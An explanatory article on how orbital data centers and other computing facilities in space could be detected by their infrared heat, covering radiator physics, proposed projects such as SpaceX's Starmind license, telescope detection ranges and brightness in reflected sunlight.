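# Detecting Computation in Space by Its Heat

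## Heat, radiators and infrared light

A computer in space turns almost all the power it draws into heat, which it can shed only as infrared light. Observers can use that light, along with other traces such as the launches that carry the hardware, to learn whether large computing facilities exist off the Earth and where they are. The question has become practical because companies have begun to propose orbital data centers, which are satellites or groups of satellites used mainly to compute for users elsewhere. SatNews, a trade outlet, reported in March 2026 that Starcloud had put the first Nvidia H100, a data-center chip for artificial intelligence, into orbit the previous November. The same physics applies to a facility near Jupiter or a machine built by another civilization, so the subject also draws on asteroid astronomy and the search for extraterrestrial technology.

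Monitoring computation in space involves three separate questions. Detection means establishing that an object is there, as when an infrared telescope records a warm point of light on a path that matches no cataloged object. Identification means establishing what the object is and does, for example that it is a bank of processors rather than a television relay. The right to verify concerns whether a law or agreement requires the operator to give an inspector access to the operating logs, or whether the operator can refuse. A better telescope helps a great deal with detection, less with identification, and not at all with the right to verify.

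### Why the power becomes heat

Electricity entering a chip charges and discharges the tiny capacitances of its transistors and wires, meeting resistance along the way. The chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy, so nearly all its electrical power becomes heat. A little energy leaves with the results as radio or laser signals, but Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a sizing study from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, treats that share as negligible. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) likewise treats nearly all of a platform's electrical power as becoming low-grade heat, which is too cool to be of much further use.

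On the ground, moving air or water carries this heat away. In a vacuum, heat can still travel by conduction through the solid parts of a spacecraft, as NASA explains in its guide to thermal control for small satellites, but it leaves the spacecraft only as radiation unless the spacecraft ejects hot matter. It could, for instance, boil water and vent the steam, but a facility of one gigawatt (1 GW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor) would have to boil off some 440 kilograms of water every second, or 38,000 tonnes a day. A permanent installation therefore needs radiators, surfaces that shed waste heat as infrared light.

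### The radiation laws

Everything warmer than absolute zero emits light. Physicists start from the blackbody, an ideal emitter whose spectrum depends only on its temperature. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives its total output:

P = σAT⁴

Here P is the power in watts, A the emitting area in square meters, T the temperature in kelvin, and σ a constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. A real surface emits only a fraction of what a blackbody emits at the same temperature. This fraction is its emissivity, ε, so the law for a real surface is P = εσAT⁴. Turyshev takes 0.8 to 0.95 as the usual range of emissivity for radiators.

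Under Wien's law, the wavelength at which emission peaks, in microns (millionths of a meter), is 2,898 divided by the temperature in kelvin. The Sun's surface, at about 5,800 K, peaks near 0.5 microns, in visible light. A radiator at 300 K (27 °C) peaks near 9.7 microns. That is well within the thermal infrared, the band from roughly 3 to 100 microns where objects between about 30 and 1,000 K emit most strongly.

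The distance between those two peaks matters to engineers because a surface can behave differently in each band. NASA's guide describes matte white paint as absorbing little sunlight while emitting infrared efficiently. Radiators need a coating like this, which is bright to the eye but nearly black at 10 microns.

### How large a radiator has to be

A flat panel with both faces open to space has two square meters of emitting surface for every square meter of panel. At 300 K and an emissivity of 0.9, each square meter of panel radiates about 830 watts, so radiating 1 GW takes about 1.2 square kilometers of panel. At 330 K (57 °C), it takes about 0.8 square kilometers. The table gives results from the same formula at other temperatures. The formula leaves out any heat the panel absorbs from its surroundings.

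| Radiator temperature | Peak wavelength | Heat shed per m² of two-sided panel | Panel area for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 K | 29 microns | 10 W | 98 km² |
| 300 K | 9.7 microns | 830 W | 1.2 km² |
| 330 K | 8.8 microns | 1,210 W | 0.8 km² |
| 370 K | 7.8 microns | 1,910 W | 0.5 km² |
| 400 K | 7.2 microns | 2,610 W | 0.4 km² |

The power radiated per unit area rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a hotter radiator can be smaller and lighter. Designers therefore want to run radiators hot, but the chips limit how hot they can go. Heat flows only from warmer to cooler, so the processors must be hotter than the radiator by the sum of the temperature drops across the packaging, the cold plates and the coolant loop. Turyshev points out that a radiator at 350 K is already at 77 °C before any of those drops are added. *MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* notes that hotter semiconductors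 leak more current, lose timing margin and fail sooner. The practical range for radiators is therefore about 300 to 400 K, so an observer knows roughly which wavelengths to search.

Published radiator areas need care to compare because authors measure area differently. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) calculates 38 square meters for a 40-kilowatt satellite at 370 K, counting both sides of a 19-square-meter panel. Turyshev's figure of about 1,500 square meters per megawatt at 350 K is also emitting surface, and it allows for the spacecraft blocking part of the radiator's view of the sky. SatNews gives a smaller area, 1,200 square meters per megawatt, for a much cooler radiator at 20 °C. That is possible only if the figure is the area of a panel that radiates perfectly from both faces. The same article quotes an industry white paper's claim that going from 20 to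 60 °C can halve the area, but the fourth-power law gives a saving of about 40 percent.

All these sums assume that the radiator faces nothing but cold, empty sky. Near the Earth it also absorbs direct sunlight, sunlight reflected off the planet, and the planet's own infrared glow. The net form of the law subtracts them:

P = A(εησT⁴ − q)

The factor η is the effective share of the radiator's view that is open to deep space, and q is the environmental heat absorbed per square meter. Sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun delivers 1,361 watts per square meter. One of the best coatings in NASA's list, a silver-backed plastic film, absorbs about 8 percent of it when new, so a face pointed directly at the Sun would absorb about 110 watts per square meter, roughly a quarter of what that face emits at 300 K. Coatings absorb more sunlight as they darken with age. The Earth's infrared is harder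 to avoid absorbing, because it arrives at much the same wavelengths as the radiator emits, and a surface that emits well at a given wavelength also absorbs well at that wavelength.

Designers can limit the heat a radiator absorbs mostly through its placement, by turning it edge-on to the Sun or putting it behind a shade, and by facing it as far away from the Earth as possible. In Turyshev's model, absorbed heat equal to 20 percent of the emission raises the required area by 25 percent, and 40 percent raises it by 67 percent. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) considers a favorable case, with solar cells on the sunward face of each panel and the radiator on the shaded back. The design relies on about 370 watts per square meter from the back face at 20 to 30 °C, and the paper finds that heat from the Earth is modest even at an altitude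 of 600 km.

According to NASA's *Active Thermal Control System (ATCS) Overview* (2021), the International Space Station's main cooling system can reject 70 kilowatts through six radiators, each 23.3 by 3.4 meters. Four smaller radiators serve the solar-power equipment and can reject up to 14 kilowatts each. A 1 GW facility would have to reject about 14,000 times as much heat as the main system. The six main radiators have a combined area of about 475 square meters, so they reject roughly 150 watts per square meter, less than a fifth of the ideal figure at 300 K. Much of the shortfall is due to their lower temperature. The ammonia coolant leaves the pumps at about 3 °C, and the target temperature at the radiator outlet is −40 °C. At the same heat rejection per square meter, a 1 GW facility would need nearly 7 square kilometers of radiators.

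On a solar-powered facility, both the radiators and the solar arrays give off heat. If the solar cells convert 30 percent of the sunlight they absorb, the arrays must shed more than two gigawatts of heat for each gigawatt of electricity they produce. Turyshev's base case, for 1 megawatt of computing, has 5,640 square meters of solar array and 2,500 square meters of radiator.

### Orbits, distance and flux density

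Most proposals place the hardware in low Earth orbit (LEO), which extends to about 2,000 km above the surface. A satellite there circles the Earth in roughly one and a half to two hours and, on many orbits, spends a substantial part of each circuit in the Earth's shadow. A sun-synchronous orbit passes near the poles and keeps the same orientation to the Sun throughout the year. If it follows the line between day and night, the satellite has almost constant sunlight. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* treats such an orbit at 1,000 km as free of eclipses, though the tilt of the Earth's axis still causes short eclipses around one solstice.

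Geosynchronous orbit (GEO) is about 36,000 km up, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day. Eclipses there occur only in certain seasons and last up to 69 minutes. *MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* estimates that getting through them requires 9.6 to 19.2 tonnes of batteries per megawatt. Distances farther from the Earth are easier to give in astronomical units (AU). One AU is the mean distance from the Earth to the Sun, about 150 million km. Jupiter orbits at 5.2 AU and Neptune at 30 AU.

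Light from a source spreads over a larger sphere as it travels. The power crossing each square meter at a distance d follows the inverse-square law, F = P/(4πd²), so doubling the distance cuts the flux to a quarter. A facility emitting 1 GW equally in all directions delivers about 8 × 10⁻⁵ watts per square meter at 1,000 km, 6 × 10⁻⁸ at 36,000 km, and 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ at 1 AU. A flat panel emits unevenly, so it is twice as bright as this average when viewed face-on and almost disappears when viewed exactly edge-on. Sunlight follows the same law, falling to about 50 watts per square meter at Jupiter and 1.5 at Neptune.

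Telescopes record only part of the spectrum at a time, so astronomers usually quote flux density, the power received per unit of area and frequency. Their unit is the jansky (Jy), equal to 10⁻²⁶ watts per square meter per hertz. A 300 K radiator emits about 95 percent of its power between 5 and 50 microns, a span of about 5.4 × 10¹³ hertz. Spreading the flux from 1 GW at 1 AU over that span gives an average of about 0.006 Jy. Whether a telescope can detect that depends on its mirror, its detectors and the glow of the sky behind the source.

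### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. This minimum is proportional to temperature, and at room temperature it is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Modern computers use a billion times more, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025).

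The size of the gap depends on what counts as an operation. Whitelam (2026), in *Evolutionary design of thermodynamic logic gates and their heat emission*, puts a simple logic step in CMOS, the transistor technology of nearly all present chips, at 10⁴ to 10⁶ kT, and a floating-point calculation at upwards of 10⁸ kT. The H100's efficiency is consistent with the second figure. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* puts it at about 1.4 × 10¹² floating-point operations per joule, so each operation uses some 250 million times the energy of erasing a single bit at the limit. That comparison is a little unfair, since one floating-point operation involves a great many bits. But on Whitelam's numbers, even a simple logic step in present chips uses at least four orders of magnitude more energy than the limit. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access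 memory* (2026) attributes the excess in CMOS largely to the discharge of the capacitors that hold each bit.

Conventional chips will probably not close this gap. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the energy of a useful computation from about 100 joules in the 1940s to trillionths of a joule in recent accelerators. It puts the usual estimate of the minimum for CMOS chips at about a tenth of a trillionth of a joule, which is still tens of millions of times the Landauer limit. That limit applies only to erasing data, so a machine that never deleted data could in principle avoid this minimum energy use. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes this approach, which is called reversible computing.

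Because the gap is so large, an observer can measure a facility's power well from its heat but can estimate its computing only poorly. If engineers made chips a thousand times more efficient, a facility could do the work of today's 1 GW on 1 MW and emit a thousandth of the infrared, or it could keep using 1 GW and compute a thousand times as much. Recent history suggests the second is more likely. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) finds that as AI systems came to need less energy for each piece of text they produced, demand grew faster than efficiency, so total energy use rose.

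## The orbital data centers proposed, licensed and flown

Nobody has yet built anything close to a gigawatt facility in space. Google's test satellite of October 2026 has 1,000 watts of solar power, and AI1, the satellite SpaceX plans to mass-produce, would draw 150 to 250 kilowatts. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites' use of radio, authorized SpaceX to operate up to a million data center satellites.

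Nearly every satellite carries a computer, but a satellite is an orbital data center only if it computes for users elsewhere. An Earth-observation satellite that searches its own photographs for ships and radios down only their positions is processing its own data. An orbital data center also gives nearly all its electricity to the chips, whereas an observation satellite divides its power among the processor, camera, radio and steering. At small scale, an observer could not tell the two apart by their heat, because a satellite that uses a kilowatt to analyze photographs is as warm as one that uses a kilowatt to answer customers' questions.

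China's Three-Body Computing Constellation is a borderline case of an orbital data center. The company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched its first twelve satellites in May 2025 and plan a network of about 2,800. The satellites share work over laser links, much as servers in a data center do, but much of that work is analyzing observations made by satellites.

### From a paper design to test satellites

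The current wave of proposals dates from 2024, when Lumen Orbit, an American startup now called Starcloud, published a design for a single 5 GW facility with solar arrays about 4 km on a side. The arrays would cover about 16 square kilometers and intercept nearly 22 GW of sunlight, so generating 5 GW would require converting about 23 percent of it, which good silicon cells can do. Cooling the computers would take about 6 square kilometers of two-sided radiator at 300 K. Including heat from the arrays, the structure would give off about four times as much heat as its chips alone.

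Starcloud's first satellite, which carried an H100 chip into orbit in November 2025, weighed about 60 kilograms. The chip draws at most 700 watts, one seven-millionth of the power in the 2024 design. Stewart (2026), in *Major Legal Breakthrough & The "Smoking Gun" in Our Fight*, an update to a petition against SpaceX's plan, reports that the satellite trained a very small language model, NanoGPT, and ran Google's Gemma model. Stewart submitted the flight to the FCC as evidence that SpaceX's system was not the first of its kind and so deserved no exemption from the usual rules. The flight shows that a data-center chip can work in orbit, but it is weak evidence about cooling at scale, because less than one square meter of panel at 300 K can shed 700 watts.

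Google announced Project Suncatcher, its orbital data center program, in November 2025. The design has 81 satellites flying within about a kilometer of a central point and exchanging data by laser. The October 2026 test satellite carries four of Google's AI chips (TPUs), according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk's 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. The article also mentions a Chinese satellite called Supercomputing-1, launched in September, and an Intel proposal from August for data center satellites in two tiers. Starcloud hopes to launch its second spacecraft in 2027.

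Starcloud, the rocket company Blue Origin and the startup Cowboy Space have each filed plans with the FCC for fleets of orbital data centers. Such a filing indicates where a company wants to put satellites and how many it wants room for, but it is poor evidence that they will exist, because a company can file before building any.

### The Starmind license

SpaceX applied to the FCC on January 30, 2026, for what it then called the SpaceX Orbital Data Center system and now calls Starmind. The FCC (2026) opened the application to comment within days. In its notice, it quoted SpaceX's description of the system as a first step toward a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can harness the full power of its star.

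SpaceX's *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, an attachment to the application, requested orbits between 500 and 2,000 km, some sun-synchronous and some inclined at 30 degrees to the equator. The FCC granted a narrower range, 500 to 1,002 km according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Inclination affects the heat an observer would see, because satellites in the 30-degree orbits pass through the Earth's shadow on every circuit and must either carry enough batteries to keep computing or let their processors and radiators cool each time.

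SpaceX cannot yet use every altitude in the granted range. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026) reports that the FCC accepted the company's debris plan for satellites below 600 km. To go higher, SpaceX must apply for a modification and submit a final debris plan. That condition affects four of the six proposed altitude bands, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026).

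The authorization covers only backup radio links and the radio channels for tracking and commanding the satellites in an emergency, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. The satellites' ordinary traffic would travel by laser to SpaceX's Starlink network, which would pass it to the ground. The FCC also reviewed the fleet's debris precautions, but it has not certified that the computers or their cooling will work.

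The FCC ordinarily requires an operator to deploy half its satellites within six years and all of them within nine, and to post a bond that rises from $1 million to $5 million. In its *Waiver Requests*, filed with the application, SpaceX sought exemption from both requirements. It argued that the rules exist to stop operators from hoarding radio frequencies, which its system could not do because it would use radio only for backup and claim no protection from interference. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) reports a different concern from Peter Plavchan, an astronomer at George Mason University, who wrote that an operator could fill every useful altitude with cheap satellites and so keep everyone else out. SpaceX's argument about frequencies does not address this concern about orbits.

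The FCC's order, DA 26-1273, sets later deadlines than the ordinary rules do. According to IBTimes UK, SpaceX must have one satellite in service by November 25, 2033, then 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. If it misses a deadline, it loses the authorization. The license runs for 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that the first satellite is working.

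To meet the later deadlines, SpaceX would have to go from 100,000 satellites to 500,000 between 2035 and 2038, which means adding about 365 a day. In the final two years it would have to add about 685 a day. Neither figure includes replacements for satellites that fail. Even at the lower rate, SpaceX would launch about as many satellites each month as the whole Starlink network had in space when the FCC issued the order, which was just over 11,000.

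An outside observer can learn much more from the public file about the satellites' positions than about their work. In the technical attachment, SpaceX commits to registering each satellite with the US military's tracking squadron before launch, giving each a unique telemetry marker, and publishing predicted positions and planned maneuvers. There is much less detail about the hardware. Amazon complained to the FCC that SpaceX had not described the design of its satellites, and Broadband Breakfast found no specifics about them in the application letter.

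The attachment also says that some dead satellites would burn up in the atmosphere, while others would go into orbit around the Sun or into disposal orbits so high that they would take more than 200 years to sink back to 2,000 km. Sunlight would still warm a retired satellite, so it would remain a faint infrared source long after its processors stopped producing heat.

### AI1's power, mass and radiators

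SpaceX's publicity supplied the missing details. The company unveiled AI1 in June 2026, and TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) reported that the satellite would be 20 meters tall and 70 meters across when deployed. In August, SpaceX's project web page, *Starmind*, listed the computing payload's power as 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 on average. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, later raised the peak to 250 kilowatts, enough for a rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin processors, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite*, a retailer's blog post. He also said that processors answering queries around the clock average about two-thirds of their peak power, which would put the new average near 167 kilowatts.

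SpaceX gives AI1's efficiency as 70 kilowatts per ton, which implies a satellite of about 2.1 tons at the original peak of 150 kilowatts. *SpaceX wants 1m extra satellites* (Forrester, 2026) quotes parts of the company's application, which assumed 100 kilowatts per tonne, so that launching a million tonnes a year would add 100 GW of computing annually. AI1 as described in August falls about 30 percent short of that ratio. The 250-kilowatt version would exceed it if its mass stayed the same, but a larger array and more processors would presumably add weight.

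New Atlas describes 110 square meters of double-sided radiators, which carry liquid coolant and stay edge-on to the Sun. If that figure is the area of the panels, their two faces provide 220 square meters of emitting surface. At an emissivity of 0.9, that surface must be at about 340 K (67 °C) to shed 150 kilowatts and about 386 K (113 °C) to shed 250 kilowatts. Heat absorbed from the Earth would raise both temperatures, and the chips would have to be hotter than the radiators.

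The first temperature is demanding but plausible for electronics. The second is near the top of the practical range, and SpaceX could hardly sustain it with ordinary processors. TechSpot reported up to 110 square meters of radiator in June, before the increase in power, so New Atlas may have combined an old radiator area with a new power figure. Shedding 250 kilowatts at 340 K would take about 183 square meters of panel. It is also possible that a satellite would reach peak power only in short bursts, since at two-thirds of that power a 110-square-meter radiator would settle near 349 K.

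The solar array is larger than the radiator. Generating 250 kilowatts with cells that convert 23 to 30 percent of sunlight requires roughly 600 to 800 square meters of array. The whole satellite fits within a rectangle of 20 by 70 meters, or 1,400 square meters, and the array and radiators would fill perhaps half to two-thirds of it.

The following table sets these designs beside the hardware in orbit. Entries marked "calc." come from the sums above or from the same formulas.

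| Project | Electrical power | Area | Mass | Orbit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumen Orbit design | 5 GW | 16 km² of array; 6 km² of radiator at 300 K (calc.) | — | Sun-synchronous | Paper design, 2024 |
| Starcloud's first satellite | Up to 0.7 kW for the H100 | Under 1 m² of radiator at 300 K (calc.) | About 60 kg | LEO | Launched November 2025 |
| Suncatcher test satellite | 1 kW | About 2.5 m² of array (calc.) | — | LEO | Launched October 2026 |
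| AI1, August figures | 150 kW peak, 120 kW average | 20 by 70 m overall | About 2.1 tons (calc.) | Sun-synchronous | In development |
| AI1, November figures | 250 kW peak | 110 m² of radiator; 600–800 m² of array (calc.) | — | 500–1,002 km | Licensed with conditions |
| One million AI1 satellites | 250 GW peak (calc.) | 110 km² of radiator (calc.) | At least 2 million tons (calc.) | 500–1,002 km | Licensed with conditions; none launched |

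SpaceX claimed in its application that computing in space could eventually use more electricity than the US economy. The United States uses a little under 500 GW on average. A million satellites averaging 167 kW would use about a third of that, so exceeding US consumption would require either a fleet about three times the licensed size or more powerful satellites.

### One structure or a swarm

Fifty of Lumen Orbit's structures would match the 250 GW peak power of a million AI1 satellites and, at the same efficiency, give off about the same heat. Each structure would be several kilometers wide, so pumps would have to push coolant from the processors to distant radiators, and crews or robots would have to assemble the pieces from many launches. An AI1 satellite would leave the factory complete, with its radiators a few meters from its chips, and a coolant leak would disable one rack. SpaceX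 therefore describes the project as one of mass production, with a factory in Bastrop, Texas, that could begin turning out thousands of satellites in late 2027.

Each satellite in a swarm needs its own propulsion, steering and laser terminals, and the satellites may be far apart. If SpaceX spread a million satellites evenly through the licensed altitudes, neighbors would be some 60 to 70 km apart, whereas processors in a ground data center are meters apart. This distance matters little when each rack answers queries independently, but it matters more when thousands of processors train one model together and must constantly exchange data. Google's design therefore packs its satellites into a tight cluster.

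A 5 GW structure radiates 20,000 times as much computing heat as one AI1 satellite at peak, so by the inverse-square law the same telescope could detect it from about 140 times as far away, other things being equal. Dividing a facility into satellites makes each piece fainter, but in low Earth orbit it also spreads the pieces around the planet, so observers nearly everywhere would have some overhead. An operator could not hide a fleet of a million similar satellites, but it could more easily hide one unusual satellite among them, because an inspector could not tell from the fleet's total heat what any particular rack was computing.

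### The dispute over cooling and viability

SpaceX presents cooling as an advantage of putting data centers in space. On its project page, the company says that heat "radiates freely into the vacuum" and that its satellites cut the power used for cooling by an order of magnitude because they need no chillers, fans or cooling towers. It made the same case to the FCC in March in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), which listed radiative cooling and solar energy as resources for the system to exploit.

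The consultancy Forrester takes nearly the opposite view in *SpaceX's Million‑Satellite Ambition*. It argues that radiators for megawatts of heat would be far larger than anything on present satellites, add mass and make collisions more likely, and that heat could limit orbital data centers more than launch capacity does. An April 28, 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates programs for Congress, is more measured. According to IBTimes UK's summary, it names heat management and collision risk as significant challenges and warns that crowded orbits could also endanger crewed missions.

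SpaceX and Forrester can both be right, because they disagree largely over what to measure. SpaceX counts the electricity used for cooling, and a radiator uses little, mainly for pumps. Forrester counts the area and mass of the cooling equipment, which are far more limited on a satellite than for a cooling tower on the ground.

Forrester's warning about megawatt systems applies more directly to a structure like Lumen Orbit's than to AI1, which would shed at most a quarter of a megawatt. Splitting a facility into a swarm shortens the coolant loops but does not reduce the total radiator area needed for a given power and temperature. AI1 would still be a large step beyond anything in service, rejecting two to three and a half times as much heat as the International Space Station's main cooling system from less than a quarter of the panel area, mostly by running far hotter. Mass is also a tight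 constraint, because every kilogram per square meter of radiator would take up about 5 percent of the satellite's 2.1 tons.

The design is therefore physically possible, at least at 150 kilowatts, but nobody has shown that such radiators can be light, cheap and durable enough in large numbers. According to Broadband Breakfast, Google's engineers list heat management among their own project's unsolved problems, along with fast links to the ground and reliability in orbit, and expect the economics to become realistic by the mid-2030s. Jeff Bezos, who founded Blue Origin, predicted in October 2025 that large data centers in space would arrive within 20 years. The National Law Review notes that the industry has yet to prove the idea feasible, and SpaceX has warned its investors about the venture's viability.

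Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX's application. Amazon and Viasat compete with SpaceX, while the astronomers fear that the satellites will spoil observations from the ground. Amazon, which is building a satellite network to rival Starlink, called the proposal a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan," according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). In March, Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, had told Amazon to focus on its own launches. In response to concerns about debris, SpaceX promised, among other measures, to test its satellites at low altitude before raising them.

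Outsiders could test the cooling claims on SpaceX's first AI1 satellites. A radiator at 340 K emits most strongly at 8.5 microns and one at 386 K at 7.5 microns, so observers could estimate a satellite's radiator temperature by measuring its brightness at several wavelengths with an infrared telescope.

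## How bright a computing facility is and how far away it can be seen

An infrared telescope can measure a radiator's temperature only if it receives enough of the radiator's heat to distinguish it from noise. An object's detection range is the greatest distance at which a given telescope can do this. For a telescope as sensitive as a military one from the 1980s, a satellite like AI1 has a detection range of about 300,000 km, most of the way to the Moon. A 1 GW facility has a range of about 23 million km, some 60 times the Moon's distance. Both figures assume that the telescope is already pointing toward the object.

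### The range formula

The inverse-square law gives the flux from a source of power P as P/(4πd²) at a distance d, but a detector responds only to the share of it within its band of wavelengths. If f is that share and F is the weakest flux the telescope can register, the range is

d = √(fP / 4πF)

The range therefore grows as the square root of the power. It increases tenfold if the facility has a hundred times the power, or if the telescope can detect a hundredth of the flux.

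Ground-based telescopes mostly look for warm objects between 8 and 13 microns, where the atmosphere is fairly transparent. A blackbody emits about 32 percent of its power in that band at 300 K and about 34 percent at 400 K, so across the practical range for computer radiators, temperature hardly affects how far away a telescope can see them. A much hotter source emits a smaller share in the band, about 15 percent at 800 K, because most of its light has shorter wavelengths.

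### Monitoring a ban on reactors in orbit

The closest precedent for monitoring computers by their heat is *Infrared Monitoring of Nuclear Power in Space* (Hafemeister, 1989), which examined whether outsiders could check from the ground that countries were complying with a proposed ban on nuclear reactors in orbit. Soviet and American scientists proposed the ban in the late 1980s, when the Soviet Union had already put reactors in orbit to power radar satellites and the United States was developing one of its own. A reactor in space has the same cooling problem as a data center there, since it converts only a small part of its heat into electricity and must radiate the rest.

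Hafemeister based his estimate on an existing infrared telescope on Maui, Hawaii. In one second, it could detect as little as 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts per square meter between 8 and 13 microns. The strongest source he considered was the SP-100, a planned American reactor that would have produced 2.4 megawatts of heat. He estimated that the telescope could have detected it at 700,000 to 800,000 km, about twice the distance to the Moon and 20 times the altitude of geosynchronous orbit.

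The range formula reproduces his result. If all 2.4 megawatts fell within the telescope's band, the range would be 1.95 million km. With radiators at 800 K, only 15 percent of the power falls within the band, and multiplying by the square root of 0.15 reduces the range to about 765,000 km.

Weaker sources were harder to identify because ordinary satellites are warm too. A solar array of 100 square meters in full sunlight absorbs more than 100 kilowatts and radiates most of it away, so a small reactor's heat can resemble that of a satellite with no reactor. The telescope could still detect a 100-kilowatt reactor with radiators at 800 K from more than 150,000 km away, so these weaker sources are bright enough to see, at least in low orbit.

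Hafemeister also considered countermeasures. By the formula, an operator would have to cut an SP-100's signal to less than one part in 500,000 to hide it from the Maui telescope at 1,000 km. Cooler radiators would make the reactor easier to detect at these wavelengths. At 300 K, it would need about 50 times the radiator area and would emit twice the share of its heat in the telescope's band, raising the detection range to 1.1 million km.

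### The same telescope pointed at computers

The table applies the Maui sensitivity to computing hardware, with the SP-100 for comparison. The satellite's power of 175 kilowatts is slightly above the average implied by Elon Musk's latest figures for AI1.

| Source | Heat | Radiator temperature | Share in 8–13 microns | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Suncatcher test satellite | 1 kW | 300 K | 32% | 23,000 km |
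| AI1-class satellite | 175 kW | 300 K | 32% | 300,000 km |
| SP-100 reactor | 2.4 MW | 800 K | 15% | 765,000 km |
| Large facility | 1 GW | 300 K | 32% | 23 million km (0.15 AU) |
| Lumen Orbit's 2024 design | 5 GW | 300 K | 32% | 51 million km (0.34 AU) |

These figures are for blackbody sources that radiate equally in all directions, with no losses in the atmosphere. They apply when the telescope follows the object for a full second and a signal exactly at the quoted sensitivity counts as a detection. They exclude heat from the solar arrays, which can raise a satellite's total to about four times that of its processors and so double the distance at which it can be detected.

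Even without that extra heat, the Maui telescope could detect an AI1-class satellite anywhere in low Earth orbit or geosynchronous orbit whenever the satellite was above the horizon. The telescope could easily detect the 1 GW facility near the Moon, but would miss it in a one-second observation if it were as far away as Mars, which never comes closer to the Earth than about 0.37 AU.

Astronomers would express the same result as a flux density. At 1 AU, 1 GW spreads out to 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts per square meter. A 300 K blackbody emits about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its total power per hertz at 10 microns. Multiplying the two gives 8 × 10⁻²⁹ watts per square meter per hertz, or 8 millijanskys (thousandths of a jansky). The flux density stays between 8 and 9 millijanskys for radiator temperatures from 300 to 400 K, but falls below 4 at 200 K because most of the light is then emitted at longer wavelengths.

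The Maui telescope's one-second detection limit, averaged over its band, is about 350 millijanskys, or about 43 times the signal from a 1 GW facility at 1 AU. When the noise is random, the weakest detectable signal falls as the square root of the observing time, so the telescope would need about 1,900 seconds (roughly half an hour) to detect that facility. The range grows only as the fourth root of the observing time, so doubling it takes 16 times as long.

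### Atmosphere, background and threshold

The atmosphere absorbs some of the light, but range scales with the square root of the signal, so losing 20 percent of the signal shortens the range by only about 11 percent. Losses are much larger through clouds and at wavelengths outside the few bands that air lets through.

Background light is a much larger problem. The air and the telescope are close to 300 K, so they glow most strongly at the same wavelengths as a computer's radiator. If the sky emits a tenth as much as a blackbody at 280 K, each square arcsecond of it (a patch about 1/1,800 of the Moon's width on each side) shines at roughly 550 janskys at 10 microns. The 8 millijanskys from a distant 1 GW facility would be about 1/70,000 of that. Astronomers switch the telescope rapidly between the target and nearby empty sky and subtract one from the other, which removes the steady glow but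 leaves its random fluctuations. A cooled telescope above the atmosphere avoids nearly all of this background, so it can detect far weaker sources with a mirror of the same size.

The range also depends on the threshold for claiming a detection. Noise alone sometimes looks like a faint source, so astronomers commonly require a signal at least five times the noise. If the Maui figure is the flux at which signal and noise are equal, this requirement divides all the ranges in the table by the square root of five, reducing the AI1-class satellite's range to about 134,000 km and the 1 GW facility's to 0.07 AU.

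Searching is harder than checking a known position. A camera covering one square arcminute at a time would need about 150 million one-second exposures to cover the whole sky, or nearly five years of continuous observing, and any object in the solar system would move during that time. The ranges above therefore describe how far away a telescope could examine an object already under suspicion. Only a wide-field survey could find an unsuspected one.

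### Brightness in reflected sunlight

Satellites also reflect sunlight, and four studies from 2026 estimate how bright orbital data centers would be in visible light. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a lower number means a brighter object and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100. The star Vega is close to magnitude 0, and the faintest stars people can see under a very dark sky are about magnitude 6 or 7. The International Astronomical Union recommends that satellites at 550 km or below stay fainter than magnitude 7, with a stricter limit for satellites in higher orbits.

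The largest proposed structures would be brighter than any star in the night sky. Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, considers a 5 GW facility with a solar array about 4 km on a side, much like Lumen Orbit's. The array has about 140,000 times the area of a current Starlink satellite's panels. Starlink satellites appear at magnitudes of about 6 to 7.5, so scaling by area gives the facility a magnitude between −5.5 and −7, several times brighter than Venus at its brightest. From 550 km below, it would be 0.42 degrees across, nearly as wide as the Moon, and would be visible for about 90 minutes after sunset and before sunrise.

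Marcy's scaling assumes that the builders would control reflections as carefully as SpaceX does on Starlink, which nobody has tried on a 4 km array. Marcy also overstates how long the array would block a star, giving minutes in the abstract and several seconds in the text. A satellite in low orbit travels about 7.6 km per second, so the array would cross in front of a star in about half a second.

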